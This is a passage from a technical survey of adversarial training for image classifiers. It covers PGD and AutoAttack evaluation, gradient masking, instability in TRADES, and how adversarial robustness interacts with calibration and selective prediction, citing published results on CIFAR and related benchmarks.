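# Clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and selective prediction in adversarially trained image classifiers

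## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and the option to abstain

Adversarial training is a way of training an image classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change the label it assigns. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a label such as "ship" or "frog". Training adjusts the network's internal weights until it labels most of a large set of known pictures correctly. Ordinary training works very well for ordinary pictures but leaves the network vulnerable to pictures that someone has tampered with. Adversarial training reduces this vulnerability, but usually causes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

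When mistakes can have serious consequences, a classifier should also be able to abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person or a backup system. This works only if its confidence tends to be lower on the cases it gets wrong. Adversarial training changes both the labels a classifier predicts and its confidence in them, and the two effects need not match.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

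An adversarial example is an image to which an attacker has added a small perturbation chosen to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they could find a second one that was hard to tell from the first by eye but that the network got wrong.

Perturbations chosen to fool a network do far more damage than random noise. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person can hardly read the digits, and about half the images were still classified correctly. Chosen perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. In the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) write that most networks tolerate a great deal of random noise, yet virtually any image has some direction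 in which a tiny step changes the label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because many small changes to the input add up. If a unit multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and sums the results, changing every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), so if the weights are of equal size, the chosen changes move the sum about 55 times as far as random ones typically do. A deep network is not a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply,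 and the one-step attack they based on it worked on a wide range of models.

An attacker who can change an image without limit can make any classifier fail, so a claim of robustness needs a limit on the attacker, called the perturbation budget, ε. It is usually set to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits how much each colour value can change but allows every value to change at once (all 3,072 in a 32×32 colour image). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction.

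Goodfellow and colleagues argued for ignoring changes below 1/255 because the image file format discards that information. A budget of eight levels (8/255) is well above that threshold, and the justification for it is looser, that the picture still looks much the same to a person. The benchmark study *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also tests an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, about 0.50, which limits the overall length of the perturbation. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full eight levels gives a length of 1.74 and would exceed this limit, while changing a single value by half its range would stay within it.

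Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. Because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the difference the boundary error, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. Naming the attack matters because a weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find, and so overstates robust accuracy.

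### Training as a contest between weights and perturbations

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its true label and δ for the perturbation. *L* is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The inner part maximizes the loss over the allowed perturbations, with the weights held fixed. The outer part minimizes that worst-case loss by changing the weights. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of training images and then adjusting the weights a little on the attacked batch before moving to the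 next.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the permitted budget whenever a step goes outside it. On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, to 87.3%, and the network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%. It therefore got more than half of the test images wrong under attack, including the 12.7% that it misclassified without any attack.

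Results have improved since, though less than one might expect after nine years. In the 2026 benchmark, six established methods trained with the basic form of data augmentation (random variation of the training images) have clean accuracies around 85% on CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracies range from 50% to 56% under AutoAttack, the standard test, which is a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

Adversarial training has two main forms, and Sournac and colleagues use one reference method for each. Standard adversarial training (AT) trains the network to predict the true labels of attacked images. TRADES, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, trains it to predict the true labels of clean images and penalizes any difference between its predictions on clean and attacked images. Most later methods modify AT or TRADES.

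The measurements come mainly from a handful of image collections and two networks:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and number of images, but 100 finer classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet: 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet: more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.
- WideResNet-34-10: a 34-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual width, and the customary large model in this field.
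- PreActResNet-18: an 18-layer relative with far fewer weights, useful for checking whether a result depends on size.

### Confidence and the accept-or-reject rule

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and that value, here 0.67, is called the softmax confidence. The formula does not guarantee that this confidence equals the probability that the prediction is correct.

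A classifier with the option to abstain accepts a prediction when its confidence score is at or above a threshold and abstains otherwise. The score may be the softmax confidence or another measure, such as the negative entropy that Sournac and colleagues use, which is low when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk too.

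A classifier with ordinary training can lower its error rate on ordinary images by abstaining on some of them. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a CIFAR-10 network with about 93.5% accuracy and chose thresholds to meet a target error rate on the images it accepted. With a 5% target, the system accepted 96% of test images and misclassified 4.9% of those, and with a 1% target, it accepted 79% and misclassified 0.9%.

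The table lists ten example predictions, sorted by confidence. Seven are correct. The last column shows each confidence minus 0.15.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Confidence minus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.98 | correct | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.96 | correct | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.93 | correct | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.89 | wrong | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.85 | correct | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.80 | correct | 0.65 |
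| 8 | 0.75 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.70 | correct | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.50 |

With the threshold at 0.90, the system accepts the top four predictions, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is zero. At 0.78 it accepts seven, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is one in seven, about 14%. A perfect ordering would have ranked all seven correct predictions first and reached 70% coverage with no errors, but here a confident mistake ranks fifth.

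### Calibration is not ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin is averaged across bins, weighted by bin size.

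We can split the ten predictions into the five with the highest confidence and the five with the lowest. The standard ECE uses bins of equal width, but two groups are enough here. The upper five have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, while the lower five have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60. The classifier is overconfident by 0.15 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.15. After the subtraction, the average confidences fall to 0.80 and 0.60, which match the accuracies, so the ECE is zero.

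Yet the rescaling keeps the predictions in the same order. A threshold of 0.75 on the new scale accepts the same four predictions as 0.90 did on the old one, and 0.63 accepts the same seven as 0.78. The available pairs of coverage and selective risk are therefore the same as before. But the rescaling does change which predictions a given threshold accepts, and someone who left it at 0.90 would now accept none.

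A score can also be perfectly calibrated without separating correct predictions from wrong ones. If all ten predictions have a confidence of 0.70 and seven are correct, calibration is perfect, but the only choices are to accept all ten or reject all ten. Geifman and El-Yaniv pointed out early on that a score used for abstention has to rank predictions sensibly but need not be a true probability.

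Rabanser and Papernot (2025) formalize this in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and add a complication. Temperature scaling, the most common repair for poor calibration, divides all logits by one number, *T*, before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes within an image but can change the order of confidence between images. Suppose image A has one serious rival class, 1.5 below the top logit, with the other eight far behind, while image B has all nine rivals exactly 4 below the top. At *T* = 1 the confidences are about 0.82 for A and 0.86 for B. At *T* = 2 they are about 0.68 and 0.45, which reverses the order.

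This apparently matters little in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, it consistently improved ECE but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which does reorder the images, reduced that distance the most.

### Three possible costs of robustness

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points in work by Mądry and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable or whether it reflects the data and methods of the time.

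It is hard to guess whether adversarial training improves or worsens calibration. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks with ordinary training tend to be overconfident. A training method that lowers confidence could bring it closer to accuracy, or push it so low that the network becomes underconfident. Calibration on clean images may also be a poor guide to calibration under attack.

Abstention depends on whether the confidence score still ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and attacks on ordinary networks give reason to doubt that it does. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network and got an error rate of 87%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels, so a threshold would have had to be very high to catch those errors. (Their budget applied to preprocessed images and does not translate directly into the 8/255 scale.) On MNIST, adversarial training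 cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Robust accuracy measures the drop in errors but not the confidence of those that remain, which is why Sournac and colleagues argue for testing robust classifiers with the option to abstain.

The three drawbacks are also hard to measure separately. At full coverage, selective risk is the error rate, so on clean images it is 12.7% for Mądry and colleagues' robust network and 4.8% for the ordinary one. Even if the robust network ranked its predictions equally well, its selective risk would be higher near full coverage because it has more errors to reject.

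## How PGD and AutoAttack measure robustness

Nobody can test every perturbation within a budget of 8/255, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to produce training images, is also used to test the finished network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) called PGD the most popular test of robustness and showed that it often overestimates robustness. The paper proposed AutoAttack as a minimum standard for testing new defences.

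### PGD step by step

PGD starts near a clean image *x* with true label *y* and alters it repeatedly:

$$x^{(0)} = x + u, \qquad u \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The top line is the random start, which shifts every colour value by a random amount within the budget. In the update, the sign of the gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign, so every value moves by the same step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

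The red value of 120 may again range from 112 to 128, and each step moves it by two levels. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Ten steps can move the value 20 levels, which is enough to cross the 16-level range from any start. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation that is longer than the budget allows.

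The number in a name such as PGD-10 or PGD-20 is the step count, which is a poor guide to the attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that very small steps did not give better final results. The best step size also varied between networks. Random restarts help because different starting points can lead the attack to different parts of the permitted region.

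Versions of PGD also differ in which image they return. In their own training method, Sournac and colleagues keep the image from the last step. The version in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) keeps the perturbation that gave the highest loss at any step.

### PGD after the label has changed

An attack succeeds once any wrong class scores higher than the true one, but PGD continues past that point. It usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*<sub>y</sub>, where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability the network gives to the true label. Suppose the true class has fallen to 0.40, one rival has reached 0.45, and the other eight classes share 0.15. The prediction is already wrong and the loss is 0.92. Lowering the true class to 0.02 would raise the loss to 3.9, so PGD uses its remaining steps to try to reduce that probability further.

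The probability taken from the true class has to go somewhere, and the gradient favours the class that is already ahead. With *z* for the logits, the formula that Croce and Hein give amounts to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_x \big(z_j - z_y\big)$$

Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. In the example, the most likely wrong class has a weight of 0.45, three times the combined weight of the other eight. Further steps therefore tend to turn a narrow error into a confident one, though the loss can also increase without this. If the true class has probability 0.02, the cross-entropy is the same whether one wrong class has the other 0.98 or nine have about 0.11 each, so an attacker who wants the most confident possible error needs a different loss.

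### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack contains two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. The initial step size is twice the budget, large enough to cross the permitted region in one step, and each update adds some momentum from the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the highest-loss image found so far.

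This helped less than changing the loss. On the 43 networks that Croce and Hein tested with ℓ∞ budgets, the most consistent version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD lowered that to 54.0%. Switching APGD to a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), lowered it to 48.5%:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - t}{a - c}$$

The DLR loss is (*r* − *t*)/(*a* − *c*), where *t* is the logit of the true class, *r* is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, and *a* and *c* are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class has the logit 5, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, but the softmax probabilities of the wrong classes become too small for the computer to store and are rounded to zero. The true class then gets a probability of exactly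 1, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. PGD using the cross-entropy loss has no direction to follow, even though the network predicts the same labels as before.

AutoAttack runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE) and again with a targeted form of the DLR loss (APGD-T). APGD-T targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.

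Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, rather than the largest loss within the budget. FAB uses gradients, but AutoAttack's remaining component, Square Attack, does not. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the network's output scores. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the scores closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries.

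AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB and Square. It runs each attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. This saves time without changing the robust accuracy, because one successful attack is enough to count an image as an error.

Croce and Hein argue for combining attacks because a single attack can fail badly. Compared with the best attack on the same network, APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points, Square by up to 70, FAB by up to 59 and APGD-T by at most 12. On 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and it was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of the original paper, which had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps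 each.

### Which images AutoAttack returns

AutoAttack returns a set of images as well as an accuracy, and many of these images are unperturbed. Its public code starts with a copy of the clean test set and replaces an image only when an attack on it succeeds. The table applies this rule to the released CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, for which Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The counts follow from those two figures and the 10,000 test images.

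| Clean prediction | What AutoAttack does | Image returned | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | runs no attack | the clean image | 1,286 |
| correct | runs all four attacks, and all fail | the clean image | 4,404 |
| correct | runs attacks until one succeeds | the perturbed image from that attack | 4,310 |

The original photographs make up 57% of the images AutoAttack returned. APGD-CE produced 4,239 (98%) of the perturbed images, because it runs first and the other three attacks found only 71 more errors.

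An APGD run continues after it first finds a misclassified image. The version in the software library Torchattacks completes all its steps and overwrites the stored image whenever the latest one is misclassified. It therefore returns the most recent misclassified image, which may not be the first to change the label or the one with the highest loss. As a result, many of the misclassified images from APGD-CE have gone through further steps that push down the probability of the true class. FAB, by contrast, returns points on or very close to the decision boundary, according to Croce and Hein. The two leading classes are nearly tied there, so neither can have much more than half the probability.

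AutoAttack was built to count errors, not to produce worst-case confidence. If a system can abstain, an attacker might perturb the 1,286 images that are already wrong to make the network more confident in its mistakes. The attacker might also perturb the 4,404 that stay correct to lower their confidence until the system rejects them. AutoAttack returns both groups with their clean confidence, so any ranking measure computed from its output doesn't account for these attacks.

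### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use for finding the adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. PGD follows these gradients, so it fails to find the examples and the network looks robust.

Very large logits are one reason PGD can overestimate robustness. One published CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, but APGD-T lowered it to 41.2%. In a separate experiment, they found that almost every entry of this network's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

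Masking can also come from a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for one such defence, whose creators had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 32.3% under APGD-T and 20.4% under Square, and a longer run of Square on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%.

A gradient attack uses more information than one that sees only the model's output scores, so it should normally succeed more often. If Square, a score-based attack, succeeds more often than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading.

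### Unstable runs of TRADES

Both of those defences were unusual designs. TRADES is a standard training method and a common baseline, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes produces masked gradients. They trained ResNet-18 networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Their default settings were CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255, batches of 256 images, a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 0.1 and β = 3, where β is the weight on the penalty for differences between clean and attacked predictions. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they measured PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. They then tested the highest-scoring version of the network with AutoAttack.

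The table gives the results of two runs with identical settings, in per cent.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable network beats the regular one on clean accuracy and PGD-10 but is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Some gap between the two tests is normal, since AutoAttack is stronger and the PGD-10 figures come from validation images, but the gap is 4 points in the regular run and 18 in the unstable run. Square, one of AutoAttack's four component attacks, accounts for most of the difference between these gaps. It is the weakest of the four on the regular network and by far the strongest on the unstable one.

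To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square. The next table gives the number of unstable runs out of the number trained.

| Dataset | Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 |
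| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 0.05 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 0.01 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |

A small β is the clearest risk factor, and small batches and large learning rates also increase the risk. The risk is much lower on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on CIFAR-100. The three runs per setting on Tiny-ImageNet are too few to show whether 200 classes are worse than 100. At β = 6, a common choice, the problem is rare but still occurs.

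These runs kept the learning rate constant, but training often lowers it in stages. When Li and colleagues lowered it in stages on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at β = 3 was unstable.

Their explanation starts with how TRADES makes its training attacks. The attack maximizes the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed image, and training then minimizes that difference. Training can do this by making the network robust, but it can also produce a loss surface so rugged that gradient steps rarely find a large difference. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the perturbations were helping it. When the instability began, the gradient of the consistency penalty spiked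 while that of the clean classification loss stayed fairly steady.

Li and colleagues detect the problem with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that ends at the image *x*<sup>(k)</sup>, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^{(k)}) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^{(k)},\; \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}) \big\rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best permitted point and the gradient stayed the same along the way. A value near zero suggests that the attack has little left to gain, and a large value suggests that it stopped where the loss could still rise substantially. FOSC suits a rugged loss surface but would miss gradient masking caused by very large logits, because a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero.

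Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a sudden large update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. To imitate this, Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous epoch. They also never select a network from an epoch with a high FOSC. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of regular runs, and the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 points to 4.5. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an established addition to adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights, did not solve the problem.

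Later work on AutoAttack supports the special role of Square. *Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) added the four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three strong robust networks, the two APGD attacks found nearly every error, and FAB and Square added almost nothing. On a fourth network, whose defence relies on masked gradients, Square raised the share of successful attacks from 76% to 87%.

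On the smallest of the three robust networks, the full sequence took about 5,800 passes through the network per image, compared with about 1,260 for the two APGD attacks. Melis and colleagues doubt that the extra computation is worthwhile for networks that do not rely on gradient masking, but it is hard to know in advance which networks those are. The unstable TRADES network, for example, came from an ordinary training run, yet its accuracy was about 19% under each APGD attack alone and 10.4% under the full sequence.

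## How the AT and TRADES objectives differ

AT trains the network to predict the true label on adversarial images, while TRADES trains it to predict the true label on clean images and penalizes differences between its outputs on the clean and adversarial versions. The choice of objective affects how much training rewards confident predictions, which matters for both abstention and accuracy.

### The AT objective

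Let *x*′ be an attacked version of the image *x*, and *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) the probability the network gives to class *k*. With cross-entropy as the loss, the inner maximization of adversarial training gives the AT loss for one image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x')\big]$$

AT uses the clean image only as the centre of the region of permitted perturbed images, and its loss has no term for the network's output on the clean image.

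The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so updating the weights on an attacked image might not reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at the attacked image gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, because its units are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

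Adversarial training needs a fairly strong attack and a fairly large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted one class for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

### From robust error to the TRADES penalty

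Zhang and colleagues started from an exact split of the robust error into the natural error, on clean images, and the boundary error, which only the attack causes:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust error of 54.2% under PGD-20, made up of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error. A training method could in principle give one part more weight than the other.

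Both parts are counts of errors, and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each with a smooth loss that bounds it from above. They worked with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a score *f*(*x*) whose sign is the prediction. The product *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive when the prediction is correct, and *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′) is negative when the attack changes the label. With φ for the smooth loss, their bound is

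$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

*R*<sub>φ</sub> is the average of φ(*y*·*f*(*x*)) on clean images. The stars mark the lowest values any classifier could reach. The function ψ depends only on φ and converts an excess in the smooth loss into an excess in the error rate. For the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), ψ is the identity, so it drops out.

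The bound holds for every data distribution, every measurable score function and every positive λ, but φ must be non-negative, at least 1 at zero, and classification-calibrated. Classification-calibrated means that choosing the less likely label always gives a higher expected loss than the best achievable. The logistic loss, log<sub>2</sub>(1 + e<sup>−α</sup>), meets these conditions.

The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error because every image that counts towards that error adds at least 1 to the sum. If an allowed perturbation brings an image to the decision boundary or across it, the product *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′) is zero or negative, so the logistic loss is at least 1. The term does not use the true label, so misclassified images near the boundary also add to it, and the bound can exceed the boundary error.

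Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound cannot be improved in general. If φ falls to zero for large arguments, some distribution, score function and λ bring the two sides arbitrarily close together. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the bound is tight for photographs. They also checked the bound on MNIST by training a small network to tell 1s from 3s. The two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

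The loss that people actually train with departs from the theorem in several ways. It leaves out ψ<sup>−1</sup>, uses a multi-class loss in place of φ, and moves λ out of the loss, where its inverse becomes the weight β = 1/λ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

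The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a network in a two-class problem assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The prediction is still correct after the attack, but the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the penalty is 1.36, compared with a clean cross-entropy of only 0.11. The theorem does not cover this loss, so it is best read as motivation for TRADES, not as a guarantee.

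The TRADES training attack maximizes the KL divergence and does not use the label. It starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself. On an image that the network misclassifies, the attack moves the output away from the current wrong answer, possibly towards the right one, whereas an AT attack always lowers the probability of the true class.

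Zhang and colleagues wrote the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two outputs, while later papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, write it as a KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output. The attack is the same for both versions because the clean output stays fixed during the attack, but in training the cross-entropy version also rewards low entropy, and therefore high confidence, on clean images.

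### What a larger β buys

TRADES has a parameter, β, that sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, whereas AT has no such setting apart from the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 and attacked them with 40 steps. The table gives most of their results for different values of β, in per cent.

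| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 99.38 | 92.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

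On CIFAR-10, raising β gains steadily less robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 1 to 5 adds only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely falls as β rises, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

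The robust accuracy figures come from PGD attacks alone, a year before AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The rows with small β warrant the most caution because Li and colleagues later found gradient masking mainly at small β, though rarely on CIFAR-10.

The sweep ends below β = 6, the value that became customary. Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 on the larger WideResNet-34-10 and got 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20. With β = 1, the same architecture had 88.6% and 49.1%. They compared both results with the network from Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.3% and 47.0%, so TRADES with β = 1 appeared to beat AT on both measures.

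That comparison makes TRADES look better than it is, because the two networks were trained with different recipes. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* cites an earlier result that AT could match almost all the later improvements, including TRADES, and examines the code to find out why. The TRADES code used a weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) of 0.0002, while the stronger AT code used 0.0005. The two also started their attacks differently and used different modes of batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values, while creating the attacks.

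The robustness of the AT baseline depends on the training recipe. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) reports a best PGD-20 accuracy of 52.7% for AT and 56.4% for TRADES on WideResNet-34-10. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, used a longer schedule and more weight decay, and reports 56.1% for AT and 56.3% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, TRADES led by 53.1% to 52.6%, but AT had the higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 84.7%. With a shared recipe, TRADES at its customary settings therefore looks more like a different point on the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than a better method.

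### How each loss treats confidence

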